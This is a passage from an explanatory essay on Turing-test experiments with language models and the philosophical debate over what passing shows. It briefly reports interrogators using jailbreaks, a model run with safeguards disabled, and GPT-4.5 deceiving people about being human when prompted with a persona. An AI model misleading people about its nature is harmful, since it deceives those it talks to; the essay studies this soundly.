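A Finnish experiment from May 2026 bears on Bergen's point. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own prompt from the description of the experiment that human players received. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. They expected the model to fail because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from, everyday Finnish differs considerably from the written language, and earlier research had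 found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis had trouble passing as majority Finns.

Thirty-six people completed the game, each acting as judge in one pairing and as human witness in another. A judge sent the same question to both witnesses, compared the answers, and repeated this at least three times before giving a final verdict. Seventeen verdicts were correct, 16 were wrong, and 3 were too uncertain to count either way. The model passed by the rule that Segersven and Henttonen had registered in advance.

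A newer model could thus write its own instructions for passing, at least when someone told it that it needed some. But the sample is small. Excluding the three undecided judges, the 95% interval for the share of correct verdicts runs from about 35% to 67%, so Finnish judges in general might be right as often as two times in three. An earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen describe, suggests that the result also depends on the subject. The language model in that test got climbing slang and facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

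### What interrogators asked

Jones and Bergen classified what their interrogators asked. Few set the kind of problem that Turing had imagined:

| What the interrogator did | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Small talk about daily life, work or personal details | 61% |
| Asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences | 50% |
| Asked outright whether the witness was human | 19% |
| Tested awareness of the situation, such as the weather or the game's screen | 13% |
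| Tested knowledge or reasoning, including current events | 12% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one game could include several of these.

Interrogators were most accurate when they wrote something strange, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions. A person who receives gibberish will probably be puzzled or annoyed, while a model may reply politely. But few interrogators tried this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway, so their accuracy doesn't prove that the method works. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps in part because models are trained on many descriptions of experiences such as falling in love.

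Interrogators most often based their verdicts on style (27%), such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation (23%). Many said only that a witness felt right. Verdicts were most accurate when they were based on how a witness handled questions, for instance by always asking one back, or on what the witness didn't know. To pass as human, a language model has to appear ignorant of some things, just as the machine in Turing's game had to get sums wrong on purpose.

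In a study in Finland, people who judged by language style did worse than chance. Segersven and Henttonen scored judgments on a scale where +1 means always right, 0 means chance and −1 means always wrong. Judgments based on language, most often on whether an answer sounded colloquial, scored −0.35. Those based on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, scored +0.14, and those based on the known habits of language models scored +0.29, though that last figure comes from only 24 judgments. Half of the judges started with language. They generally took colloquial writing as a sign of a human, and the model's prompt led it to write that way.

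The San Diego students were also more likely to ask about logic and maths, while the online workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get a witness to say something taboo. This difference doesn't explain why the students were more accurate, because they did better than the workers with all but one of the strategies that both groups used.

### The trouble with proving "no difference"

Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if interrogators were not significantly better than chance at identifying the human. A model can therefore pass simply because the sample is small.

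LLaMa won 49 of its 108 games with the students, or 45%. It passed because that is not significantly below 50%. But the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 55%, so the data are also consistent with students picking out the human in 64% of games. Most people would not call a model indistinguishable from a human at that rate.

A stricter method would set in advance the largest difference that is too small to matter, say five percentage points in either direction, and require the whole confidence interval to lie within that margin. Even if a machine won exactly half its games, this would take nearly 400 games, and LLaMa played only 247 with the persona prompt.

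The ELIZA control cannot settle the matter, because it shows only that interrogators could detect a large difference. Interrogators still chose ELIZA as the human 23% of the time, which seems high for a program that rearranges the user's own words. Jones and Bergen read those conversations and found that many interrogators had chosen ELIZA because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote that an AI would not be so rude. Sixty years after ELIZA, people expected machines to be so polite that they could mistake a clumsy program for a difficult person.

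GPT-4.5's 73% was significantly above chance, both overall and in each group, so its pass doesn't depend on proving a negative. This is the most secure finding in the study. LLaMa's pass depends on how much one is willing to conclude from the lack of a significant difference.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen ran a third study, also preregistered, to find out whether interrogators simply needed more time. Every game lasted the full 15 minutes. They recruited 205 more Prolific workers, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages in each of the two chats, up from eight. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

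| Machine witness | Wins | Games | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with persona prompt | 89 | 150 | 59% | 51–67% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona prompt | 84 | 151 | 56% | 48–63% |
| ELIZA | 16 | 95 | 17% | 11–26% |

(The intervals are simple ones that treat each game as independent.)

Both language models passed again, and GPT-5 did slightly better than the human witnesses. This largely rules out the interrogators' lack of time as the explanation for the first result.

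Time may still make a difference. The fairest comparison is with the workers in the five-minute study, who came from the same website. LLaMa's win rate was 65% with those workers and 56% in the 15-minute games, while ELIZA's was 27% and 17%. Either drop could easily be chance, but both are in the direction one would expect if more time helps judges. Within the five-minute study, judges' verdicts were also more accurate in longer games against LLaMa. On the other hand, the number of messages in the 15-minute games had no effect on accuracy. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes without giving judges any clear advantage, though the average judge asked only about five questions. Jones and Bergen say that tests of an hour or several hours might be more exacting.

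### Reading and listening instead of asking

In all these experiments the judge could ask questions. People also come across machines in comment threads, captions and other people's conversations, where they can only read. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues studied that situation in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in October 2026. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, then had 1,916 people judge whether single answers or finished conversations came from a human or a machine. Including those with automated judges, there were 72,191 tests.

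In the three language tasks, people barely beat chance:

| Task | Human answers called human | Machine answers called machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning an image | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Associating a word | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |

Guessing would give an average of 50%. Results were similar in the three vision tasks, such as naming an image's main colour or judging whose eyes had moved across a picture in a given pattern. Many of the AI systems were old and weak by the standards of 2026. Blenderbot, an early chatbot, was one of the best at passing. Judges took its conversations with other machines for human 67% of the time, more often than conversations between two people (64%). A weak model can pass when the reader can't ask it anything, and a one-word association gives the reader almost no evidence.

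The results were different when judges could ask questions. Zhang and colleagues built a phone app in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo at the same time, on any topic. Judges identified the machine every time, even when the human witnesses tried to sound like machines. GPT-3.5 sometimes announced that it was an AI when asked about politics or violence, and differences in typing speed and answer length may also have helped the judges. The researchers then ran 188 trials with 28 judges, using LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled. Judges no longer identified the machine every time, though they did better as the conversations went on. Part of GPT-3.5's failure therefore seems to have come from being trained to disclose that it was an AI, not from a lack of conversational skill.

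Speech was still harder to fake in 2025. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people in a studio talking to nine voice systems, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The systems played human roles, such as a friend back from a holiday. Then 397 listeners heard these dialogues mixed with conversations between people and judged whether the second speaker was human, making 2,968 judgments in all. They judged the voice systems to be human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system, and real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

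The researchers made the test easier for the machines by removing dialogues in which a system gave itself away, as well as many human conversations with interruptions, which most voice systems couldn't handle. The systems still failed, mostly because of how they sounded. Raters gave them near-human marks for logic and for remembering what had been said, but the systems' rhythm was too regular, and they rarely hesitated, said "um" or audibly breathed. Engineers can work on these faults, so the results will probably change soon. For now, they suggest that Turing's decision to use text in his test helps the machine more than he may have intended.

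### Machines as judges

Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human readers to tell humans from machines in transcripts of imitation tests. All of these judges were less accurate than the interrogators who had held the conversations, and the judges' overall accuracy was below chance.

Newer language models are much better than human interrogators at telling humans from language models. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether various programs could identify the human witness in 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these games. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78% and GPT-5.5 in 76%. GPTZero, a commercial detector that uses how predictable a text is to a language model, was right in 89%.

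The persona prompt made a difference here too:

| Judge | Accuracy without persona prompt | Accuracy with persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Human interrogators | 69% | 40% |

The slang and the shy teenager fooled the language models much as they fooled people. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed, because it relies on word statistics rather than character. But it detected ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 detected it every time. ELIZA is obviously a machine to anyone who follows the conversation, but its sentences don't have the same statistics as a language model's.

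In these results, "indistinguishable" means only that the interrogators missed the difference between the machines' messages and people's. A program could tell them apart in about nine pairs out of ten. The best of these programs, however, are newer than the models they judged and may have been trained on those models' output. Jones and Bergen also put their transcripts online in April 2025, so a later model could have been trained on some of these conversations.

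Machine judges did far worse in a Paris experiment, *When machines judge humanness*. It used seven language models from around the first half of 2025, including ChatGPT 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In each of 238 tests, a model could ask a single hidden witness up to ten questions. The judges correctly recognised humans in 123 of 140 tests, but they identified a machine with minimal instructions in only 3 of 49 and never identified one with a detailed persona. These figures appear in Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

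The 88% success rate with humans is therefore no sign of skill, because these models called nearly everyone human and gave that label to machines even more often than to people. A judge this trusting ruins a two-party test. Hager and colleagues' judges had to choose between two witnesses, so they couldn't call both human. That may explain part of the gap, as may the newer models.

### Unpaid, untrained and in a hurry

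Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, and others object that the interrogators in such tests have no reward for paying attention, are not experts and have too little time. The 15-minute study answers much of the objection about time, at least for conversations of that length. It doesn't address the other two, because its interrogators were again ordinary Prolific workers who earned no more for being right.

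Inattention alone would not explain GPT-4.5's 73% win rate if attentive interrogators always spot ELIZA and inattentive ones guess at random. Under those assumptions, ELIZA's 23% win rate means that about 46% of verdicts were random guesses. Random guesses pull every score towards 50%, which lowers the score of any machine that would otherwise win. GPT-4.5 must therefore have won about 93% of its games against attentive interrogators to reach 73% overall. By the same arithmetic, LLaMa's 45% among students would fall to about 43% among attentive students, who would have been right somewhat more often than wrong. The real share of random guesses is probably lower, since many of the people who chose ELIZA gave a reason.

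So simple inattention can't explain why GPT-4.5 scored above 50%, but lack of effort is harder to rule out. An interrogator with money at stake might have stopped chatting about weekend plans and tried the strange remarks that seemed to work. The human witnesses had no bonus to earn either, and a student giving short, bored answers for course credit is easier to beat than someone trying hard to be recognised as human. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

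Studies disagree on whether expertise helps people tell language models from humans. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy, in either the short games or the long ones. But participants rated their own knowledge, and there may have been few real experts among them. In Zhang and colleagues' language tasks, 33 AI experts recognised machine answers better than other judges did, and human answers about as well. Greater suspicion alone would not explain this result, because it would have made the experts misjudge more of the humans. Li and colleagues also found that the listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar.

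Training has shown less promise so far. Zhang and colleagues told some judges after each practice trial whether they had been right, then tested them without feedback. These judges improved slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The practice was brief, and nobody taught them what to look for.

A judge may also know the person being imitated well. In Wellyanto and colleagues' Personal Imitation Game, the interrogator chats with two partners for up to ten minutes, knowing whom one of them is supposed to be, and decides which is real. The researchers built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and tested it on the author's friends and colleagues. When the system and a human friend both played the author, interrogators chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When the system played against the real author, they chose the author in 13 of 20. Neither result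 differs significantly from chance. In another study they describe, acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely a certain person was to have written them. That study found that current methods failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

Wellyanto and colleagues also paid participants for correct answers, but only in the rounds played entirely with humans. Li and colleagues instead gave their listeners points and a public leaderboard, and the Finnish judges entered a raffle for gift cards. None of these experiments gave trained interrogators an hour to question a language model with a good persona prompt and paid them more for being right.

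## Does a pass show that a machine is capable?

People often fail to identify a language model in a short chat if the model has the right prompt. Philosophers disagreed about what such a result would mean long before anyone obtained it. Jones and Bergen cite a count of more than 800 separate claims and counterarguments about the test. Each of the main ones concerns a particular step of one short argument.

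### From "can't tell them apart" to "intelligent"

Stuart Shieber, the computer scientist who criticised the Loebner Prize, later compared the test to measuring a length. To check whether something is a metre long, Shieber (2004) writes, you compare it with an object that you already take to be a metre long, and see whether the two differ in length. For a machine, the full argument goes roughly like this:

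1. People are intelligent.
2. A machine that matches people in every respect that bears on intelligence is intelligent too.
3. Open conversation by text brings out all of those respects.
4. If the machine differed from people in any of them, interrogators would notice.
5. Interrogators did not notice a difference.
6. So the machine is intelligent.

Turing also appealed to fairness, arguing that if we can't tell the person from the machine, we have no grounds for calling only one of them intelligent. He likened the test to an oral examination, in which a teacher can find out, without looking inside a student's head, whether the student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

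Oral examinations work because a person who has one ability usually has others. A student who can defend a choice of words in a sonnet can almost certainly also follow a story and plan a trip to the shops. Nobody has a similar guarantee for machines, which may talk well but do little else, or talk strangely despite being able to do a great deal. Comparing machines with students therefore assumes some of what the test is supposed to establish.

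### The judge as a measuring instrument

Step 4 treats the interrogator as a measuring instrument. The philosopher Keith Gunderson parodied this in 1964 with a toe-stepping game. An interrogator puts a foot through a hole in a wall and has to tell whether a man or a woman is on the other side from the way that person steps on it. Then a box that drops rocks replaces one of the players. If the interrogator does no better than before, we should not credit the box with a person's abilities, because the interrogator can't detect most of them through a toe. The parody doesn't refute Turing, since a conversation reveals far more than a toe does, but it does mean that a pass is weak evidence of capability if the interrogator is poor at detecting differences.

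In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford argued that nobody can establish in advance whether a judge's questions will distinguish an intelligent machine from an unintelligent one. A machine that passes may be intelligent, or the judge may not have been clever enough to ask revealing questions. Knowing which questions are revealing requires an account of intelligence, which Turing had hoped to avoid needing.

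Hayes and Ford took an example from the version of the game with a man and a woman. The linguist Robin Lakoff had found that American women used more colour words than men, separating crimson from scarlet where a man would say "red". A judge who has read Lakoff has an advantage over one who hasn't. Further research may supply more such clues, and no one can say when a judge knows enough of them.

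Jones and Bergen reply that a plausible manner isn't enough to pass the three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than the real person it is compared with in at least half of the games. They argue that a model might fail for superficial reasons but can't succeed through superficial tricks alone.

Having the judge compare the machine with a real person answers the complaint about lenient judges, since leniency can't help one witness over the other. It doesn't establish what the machine was better at. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing the model, so a large part of the score depends on how the model presents itself. Comparison also isn't enough to catch a crude program unless the judge can ask questions. Psychiatrists who only read transcripts did no better than chance at telling a paranoid patient from the version of PARRY that printed its sentences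 at random. Still, a model needs some ability to use the persona prompt. ELIZA, for example, can't follow an instruction to act like a shy teenager for five minutes.

Hayes and Ford also complained that the game can record only complete success and so cannot guide research. Giunti partly answers this by separating an absolute criterion from a relative one. A machine meets the absolute criterion if interrogators mistake it for human at least as often as they correctly recognise humans. The relative criterion measures how close it comes to doing so. Researchers can therefore measure progress, but only towards being taken for a person. Hayes and Ford suspected that this quality has no definition apart from the test itself, and they noted that it can't be essential to humanity, since a person loses every game that a machine wins.

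### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block attacked the idea that good conversation is enough, whatever produces it. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that works as follows:

1. The test has a fixed length, so only a finite number of conversations can fit into it.
2. Programmers write out every one of these in which the machine's side makes sense, and store them all.
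3. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line.
4. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with everything typed so far, and again prints the next line.

The machine would pass any test of that length, but it only searches a list. Block concluded that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its answers. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings.

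Nobody could build the machine, because its table would be too large. In Jones and Bergen's games, messages could be up to 300 characters long. If an average of only two choices for each character made sense, there would be 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, sensible messages of full length. The table would need an entry for each of them just to answer the interrogator's first message, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

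Block's argument survives this because it is about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be possible. It refutes anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to pass, which Turing did not do. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) distinguishes having excellent evidence for a claim from the claim's being true. A pass could be good evidence of intelligence even though we can imagine a case where it misleads.

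The strength of the evidence depends on how well machines simpler than Block's can do. Cleverbot, which drew its replies from a store of things people had typed, worked like a small part of his table. Such a program can often reply plausibly because people tend to open conversations in the same few ways, but it fails when the judge asks something nobody has asked before. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly kept to small talk, where a stock of ordinary human conversation helps most. Language models do not look up whole replies, but they have learned from vast amounts of small talk, and these interrogators seldom tested them beyond it.

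### Seagulls and invented names

The psychologist Robert French thought Turing's argument was sound but useless. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) describes an imaginary Nordic island whose inhabitants know only one flying animal, the seagull. Their two philosophers can't agree on a definition of flight, so they decide to certify that a machine flies if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, however long they watch. The test correctly rejects bullets and soap bubbles, but it also rejects helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds. French argued that Turing's test is a test for thinking like a human being, just as the islanders' test is one for flying like a Nordic seagull.

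French proposed questions that would expose any machine that had not lived a human life. The day before the test, the interrogator asks a group of people to rate things from 0 to 10, such as "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, and dry leaves as hiding places. During the test, she asks the human and the machine 50 to 100 of these questions and judges the one whose ratings are closer to the group's to be the human. People answer from associations they never deliberately learned. For example, "Flugly" suits a teddy bear but not a film star because it reminds people of "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling.

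Some people would also fail these questions. French imagined a person exactly like us except for having eyes on their knees. Bicycles, crowded corridors and long trousers would mean something different to this person, so their ratings would differ from ours. Nobody would think them less intelligent because of where their eyes are.

In reply, Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tried to get human-like ratings from a search engine by counting how often words occur near one another. Names beginning with "Flu" appeared near "actress" in 1 of 12,216 pages about glamorous actresses, near "accountant" in 4 of 21,682 pages about accountants and films, and near "bear" in 421 of 508,833 pages about teddy bears. Turney had fixed the conversion to a 10-point scale before searching and allowed himself one attempt per question. The resulting ratings were 1 for the actress,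 2 for the accountant and 10 for the bear, the same order French had given. The bear's rating is far above the other two, but those rest on so few matching pages that their order could easily have been reversed.

Turney agreed with French that the test demands too much likeness to humans, and objected only to the claim that a machine must have lived a human life to pass it. The success of language models has since supported Turney's objection, as they learn associations from text on a far larger scale and pass the ordinary test. It also undermines French's claim in Turing's favor, that a pass guarantees human intelligence because only human experience could produce one. If a machine can learn the associations from text, the test is easier than French thought and a pass does not guarantee human intelligence.

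None of these experiments tried French's own version of the test, in which the interrogator arrives with the results of a poll. The closest is Zhang and colleagues' word-association task, in which people's answers passed for human only a little more often than machines' did. That gap is very hard to detect from a single answer, but it would add up over 100 questions.

### How much one verdict is worth

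All three objections describe ways the test result can fail to match capability, as when Block's machine passes without the ability or French's knee-eyed person fails despite having it. How strongly a pass counts as evidence of capability depends on how often each kind of mismatch happens, and one can quantify this.

Suppose that someone hides one of two systems behind a screen, and an interrogator picks it as the human. The rule for updating is:

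odds after = odds before × (first system's win rate ÷ second system's win rate)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the verdict gives no evidence of which system is being tested. The table applies the rule to Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, with ELIZA as the second system and even starting odds.

| First system | Win rates | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it is the language model, after one win |
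|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 73 ÷ 23 | 3.2 | 76% |
| GPT-4.5 without | 36 ÷ 23 | 1.6 | 61% |
| GPT-4o without | 21 ÷ 23 | 0.9 | 48% |

In the first row, a win is moderate evidence. If the games are independent, the ratios multiply, so three wins in a row would give odds of about 32 to 1.

In the last row, a win gives almost no evidence of which system was playing, even though GPT-4o can write working computer code and translate between dozens of languages, while ELIZA rearranges the user's words. A loss is no more informative, with a ratio of 79 ÷ 77, or about 1.03. More games would not help either. Reliably detecting a difference as small as 21% against 23% would take nearly 7,000 games with each system, and ELIZA would then rank as the more human of the two.

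The first ratio is higher than the last even after allowing for sampling error. Given the number of games, the first could plausibly be between 2.3 and 4.3, and the last between 0.6 and 1.5.

The first two rows are about the same model, with the same knowledge and reasoning ability, but adding a description of a character to the prompt doubled the ratio, so a win counted for twice as much. The higher figure is the right measure of whether GPT-4.5 can pass for human, because one should measure a capability with proper prompting. But the change in the ratio makes a win weaker evidence of what else GPT-4.5 can do, since only the prompt changed.

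Gary Marcus makes a similar comparison in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, writing that ELIZA beats ChatGPT unless ChatGPT has the persona prompt. That is correct only for GPT-4o, and the margin was well within chance. But Marcus had already pointed out a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which ELIZA finished ahead of GPT-3.5. In both experiments, interrogators ranked a program from the 1960s level with or above a language model that could do far more.

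### Losing by being good

Language models often lose by admitting what they are or by knowing too much, which helps explain these results. One of Jones and Bergen's interrogators correctly chose the human because that witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". Writing well can also make a witness seem like a machine. The Loebner judges who took a Shakespeare enthusiast for a computer did so partly because of her long, well-written paragraphs, which Hayes and Ford took as a sign that some people now consider such writing inhuman.

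Hayes and Ford predicted that a collection of useful AI techniques would be "both far too good and far too bad" to pass the test. An engineer could hide the superhuman abilities, but Hayes and Ford compared this to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. Computer programs are often valuable because they do what people can't.

*Beyond pass or fail* bears on this question, although its purpose was different. The researchers took short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings and asked people and language models to explain what a character was thinking. GPT-4 gave a fully correct explanation 119 times out of 120, and GPT-5 did so every time. People in the group tested alongside GPT-4 did so 295 times out of 400. The researchers then kept only the correct answers, paired each model answer with a human one, and asked judges which was which.

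A simple statistical model, using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation, could identify the source of about 98% of the GPT-4 pairs and 93% of the GPT-5 pairs. The language models were better than people at the task but would have failed an imitation test, because they were easy to recognise for reasons that had nothing to do with understanding the stories.

The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* argues that passing is good evidence of intelligence but failing is not good evidence against it. The claim about failing is safe, and the one about passing is reasonable for a long examination by someone who knows what to ask. But the ratios above are too small to support the claim about passing for a single five-minute chat.

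### What a pass does measure

*Beyond pass or fail* separates two reasons why a judge might not tell a machine's text from a person's. In a failure of encoding, the text contains no information about its source, so nobody could do better than guess. In a failure of readout, the text contains that information but the judge misses it. An ordinary imitation test gives the same result in both cases.

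The experiment suggests that both factors contributed. It measured sensitivity on a scale where 0 is chance and higher is better. When people had to find the AI's answer, their sensitivity fell from 1.36 against GPT-4 to 0.77 against GPT-5. When they had to find the human's answer, it fell from 1.10 to 0.27. The drop from 98% to 93% indicates that the answers had become more alike. But most of the information needed to tell them apart remained, and GPT-5, acting as judge, scored about 2 on both tasks.

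People missed the information partly because they still treated length as a clue. GPT-4's answers had been longer than human ones, but GPT-5's were not. Punctuation and typing errors now separated the two, and people made little use of them. Frequent chatbot users did better when they had to find the AI. The participants were reading single written answers, and the models were not told to imitate anyone, so the figures don't apply to live conversation. But live conversations can also contain clues that people miss, since the detector GPTZero identified the human in about nine out of ten of Jones and Bergen's conversations when interrogators could not.

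A pass therefore mainly measures how well a machine fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or how badly it fits the interrogator's idea of a machine. Jones and Bergen use this to explain why GPT-4.5 could seem more human than actual people. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, compares the interrogator to a judge on a television cooking contest. The winner is the cook whose dish this judge preferred that day, and a judge who hates blue cheese may mark down an excellent dish that contains it. Turing wrote in 1948 that whether we see intelligence in something depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself.

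Interrogators' expectations of chatbots also change. Cameron Jones told Communications of the ACM in 2024 that players who expect models to do well are more likely to suspect that a human is a human-sounding model. A score from 2025 therefore reflects what people believed about chatbots that year, and the same system could score higher or lower a few years later.

The test also measures whether a machine can stand in for a person in a short conversation without the other party noticing. Jones and Bergen think that models could already take over parts of jobs that consist of brief exchanges. But a customer-service agent also has to solve the customer's problem, and nobody scored the witnesses in these games for being useful. Jones suggested a more modest use for the test, checking whether people are comfortable with the way a chatbot talks to them. He called the ability behind this a flexible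 social intelligence.

Finally, the test measures deception directly. When instructed to, GPT-4.5 convinced most interrogators that it was human, although they knew that one of the two witnesses was lying. This is firm evidence that the model can sustain one lie for 5 or 15 minutes, but not that it would deceive anyone without being told to, or that it could talk a stranger into handing over money.

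### Is it evidence of general intelligence?

In February 2026, four academics at UC San Diego argued in a *Nature* comment that current language models already have general intelligence. They were the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of Jones and Bergen). Johnson, writing for the university, explains that by general intelligence they mean strong performance across many fields, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning. They do not require perfection or mastery of everything, since no person has either. They also do not require a body, and cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech.

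Chen and his co-authors grade the evidence in three tiers:

| Tier | What it takes | Met by February 2026, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not required, as few humans manage it |

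An imitation test contributes only to the lowest tier. The case for general intelligence depends on the second tier, where people have scored the models' work for correctness. Without any imitation tests, Chen and his co-authors would lose very little of their argument. The comment is a good argument for taking language models seriously, but in it a pass counts for about as much as being able to read.

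Rapaport reaches a different conclusion from much of the same evidence. He distinguishes credulous judges, who have a friendly conversation and accept what they hear, from incredulous judges, who know what intelligence involves and test for it. He thinks language models have passed with credulous judges but not with incredulous ones. He lists 18 things an incredulous judge should look for, including planning, remembering earlier conversations, revising beliefs and caring about the truth. Rapaport warns that the list may already be out of date, and it partly is, because models now carry out long tasks as agents, which requires them to plan and act. His practical point, that most users are credulous judges without realising it, has held up better. They may accept an AI-written answer at the top of a search page, for instance, so their beliefs about a system matter whether or not those beliefs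 are right.

Other commentators doubt that a pass shows much. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in *Science* in August 2024 that sounding fluent "is not conclusive proof of general intelligence" (quoted in *What I Read*, 2024). Marcus calls the test a measure of human gullibility. Many speakers at an anniversary meeting in London on 2 October 2025 shared these doubts. The programme, which appears in the Royal Society's *Celebrating the 75th anniversary of the Turing Test* (2025), included a session on whether the test was still relevant, and Communications of the ACM reported general agreement that the test should be retired. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, said that Turing had overestimated human intelligence, because people are so easy to fool. Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, thought that papers should have a half-life and that Turing's should have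 had a short one.

The speakers' favourite example, ELIZA, supports part of their case better than the whole. Some people did confide in it. But interrogators who could compare it with a person usually identified it as the machine, while the same interrogators usually judged GPT-4.5, rather than the person, to be the human. Gullibility doesn't explain that difference, and Marcus himself grants that the newer systems are better AI than the old ones. The gullibility argument does show that the verdicts can't be used to measure how much the systems have improved.

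Sarah Dillon, the Cambridge professor who counted Turing's games, also argued at the meeting that language models show the test is irrelevant because they merely predict sequences of words. Rapaport answers this well by pointing out that when he writes an essay, he is firing neurons, but he is also writing an essay, so describing a mechanism doesn't settle what it can accomplish. Dillon's other remark, that a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some of a person's intellectual operations, is harder to fault.

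### Measuring the ability itself

Setting a system a task and marking the result usually shows whether it can do the task. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, works this way. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model could use tools, which accounts for some of the rise, but the gain in ability in under two years is still large.

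Imitation scores don't measure how capable a machine is. GPT-5 even had a lower win rate than the older GPT-4.5, though its games were longer and had different participants. The scale also can't show much improvement past 50%, because a higher score means only that a machine fits people's expectations of a human better than actual people do.

Examinations have their own weaknesses. Jones and Bergen note that most benchmarks are narrow and fixed, so a model may have memorised the answers or found a shortcut. They regard the imitation test as a complement to benchmarks because an interrogator can ask anything and follow up on a weak reply. But free questioning does not require imitation. Marcus has proposed a "comprehension challenge", in which a system would watch a television programme it had never seen and answer new questions about it, such as which character is lying to whom. Its answers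 could be right or wrong, and seeming human would not help it. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, describes an article in *Science* that calls more broadly for measures of something other than whether AI can imitate, match or replace a person.

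## Did passing for human change how systems were used or how people behaved?

OpenAI, which made the model that did best in Jones and Bergen's test, has reported that such passes had little effect. Its November 2025 post *AI progress and recommendations* says that "the popular conception of the Turing test went whooshing by" while daily life kept going. It adds that people got some great new products and "not much about the world changed". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said nearly the same thing a month earlier in *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interview with the venture capital firm a16z. He said the world panicked for a week or two and then "everything just went on".

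The claim conflates whether conversational AI had a large effect with whether that effect had anything to do with its ability to pass for human.

### Which test went by?

Neither remark identifies a test. Altman conceded in the interview that people quibble over what the Turing test literally is. Later that October, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he said the first sign of passing a "spiritual Turing test" came with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-4.5 passed a controlled test five years later. That pass can hardly be what alarmed the world for two weeks, because it "barely made the news", as Deni Ellis Béchard wrote in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The public excitement Altman remembers fits the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 much better, but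 that was a product launch and involved no interrogators or score.

OpenAI also has an interest in the claim. The same post argues that AI at about today's level should carry minimal additional regulatory burdens, a position that is easier to defend if a famous milestone has just passed without trouble. Altman has since used the phrase for a different milestone. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes him proposing that everyone agree that artificial general intelligence "kinda went whooshing by", just after he complained that nobody had defined it. Without a definition, nobody can date the milestone and check what happened afterwards.

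Altman's other remarks in the a16z interview don't seem to describe a non-event. He said people dismissed the idea of general AI before ChatGPT, and "then all of a sudden they really cared". His interviewer put ChatGPT's audience at 800 million people a week, about a tenth of the world's population. Much had changed by late 2025, at least in how people used their computers, so the second question is the harder one.

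### A model that passed, and models that people used

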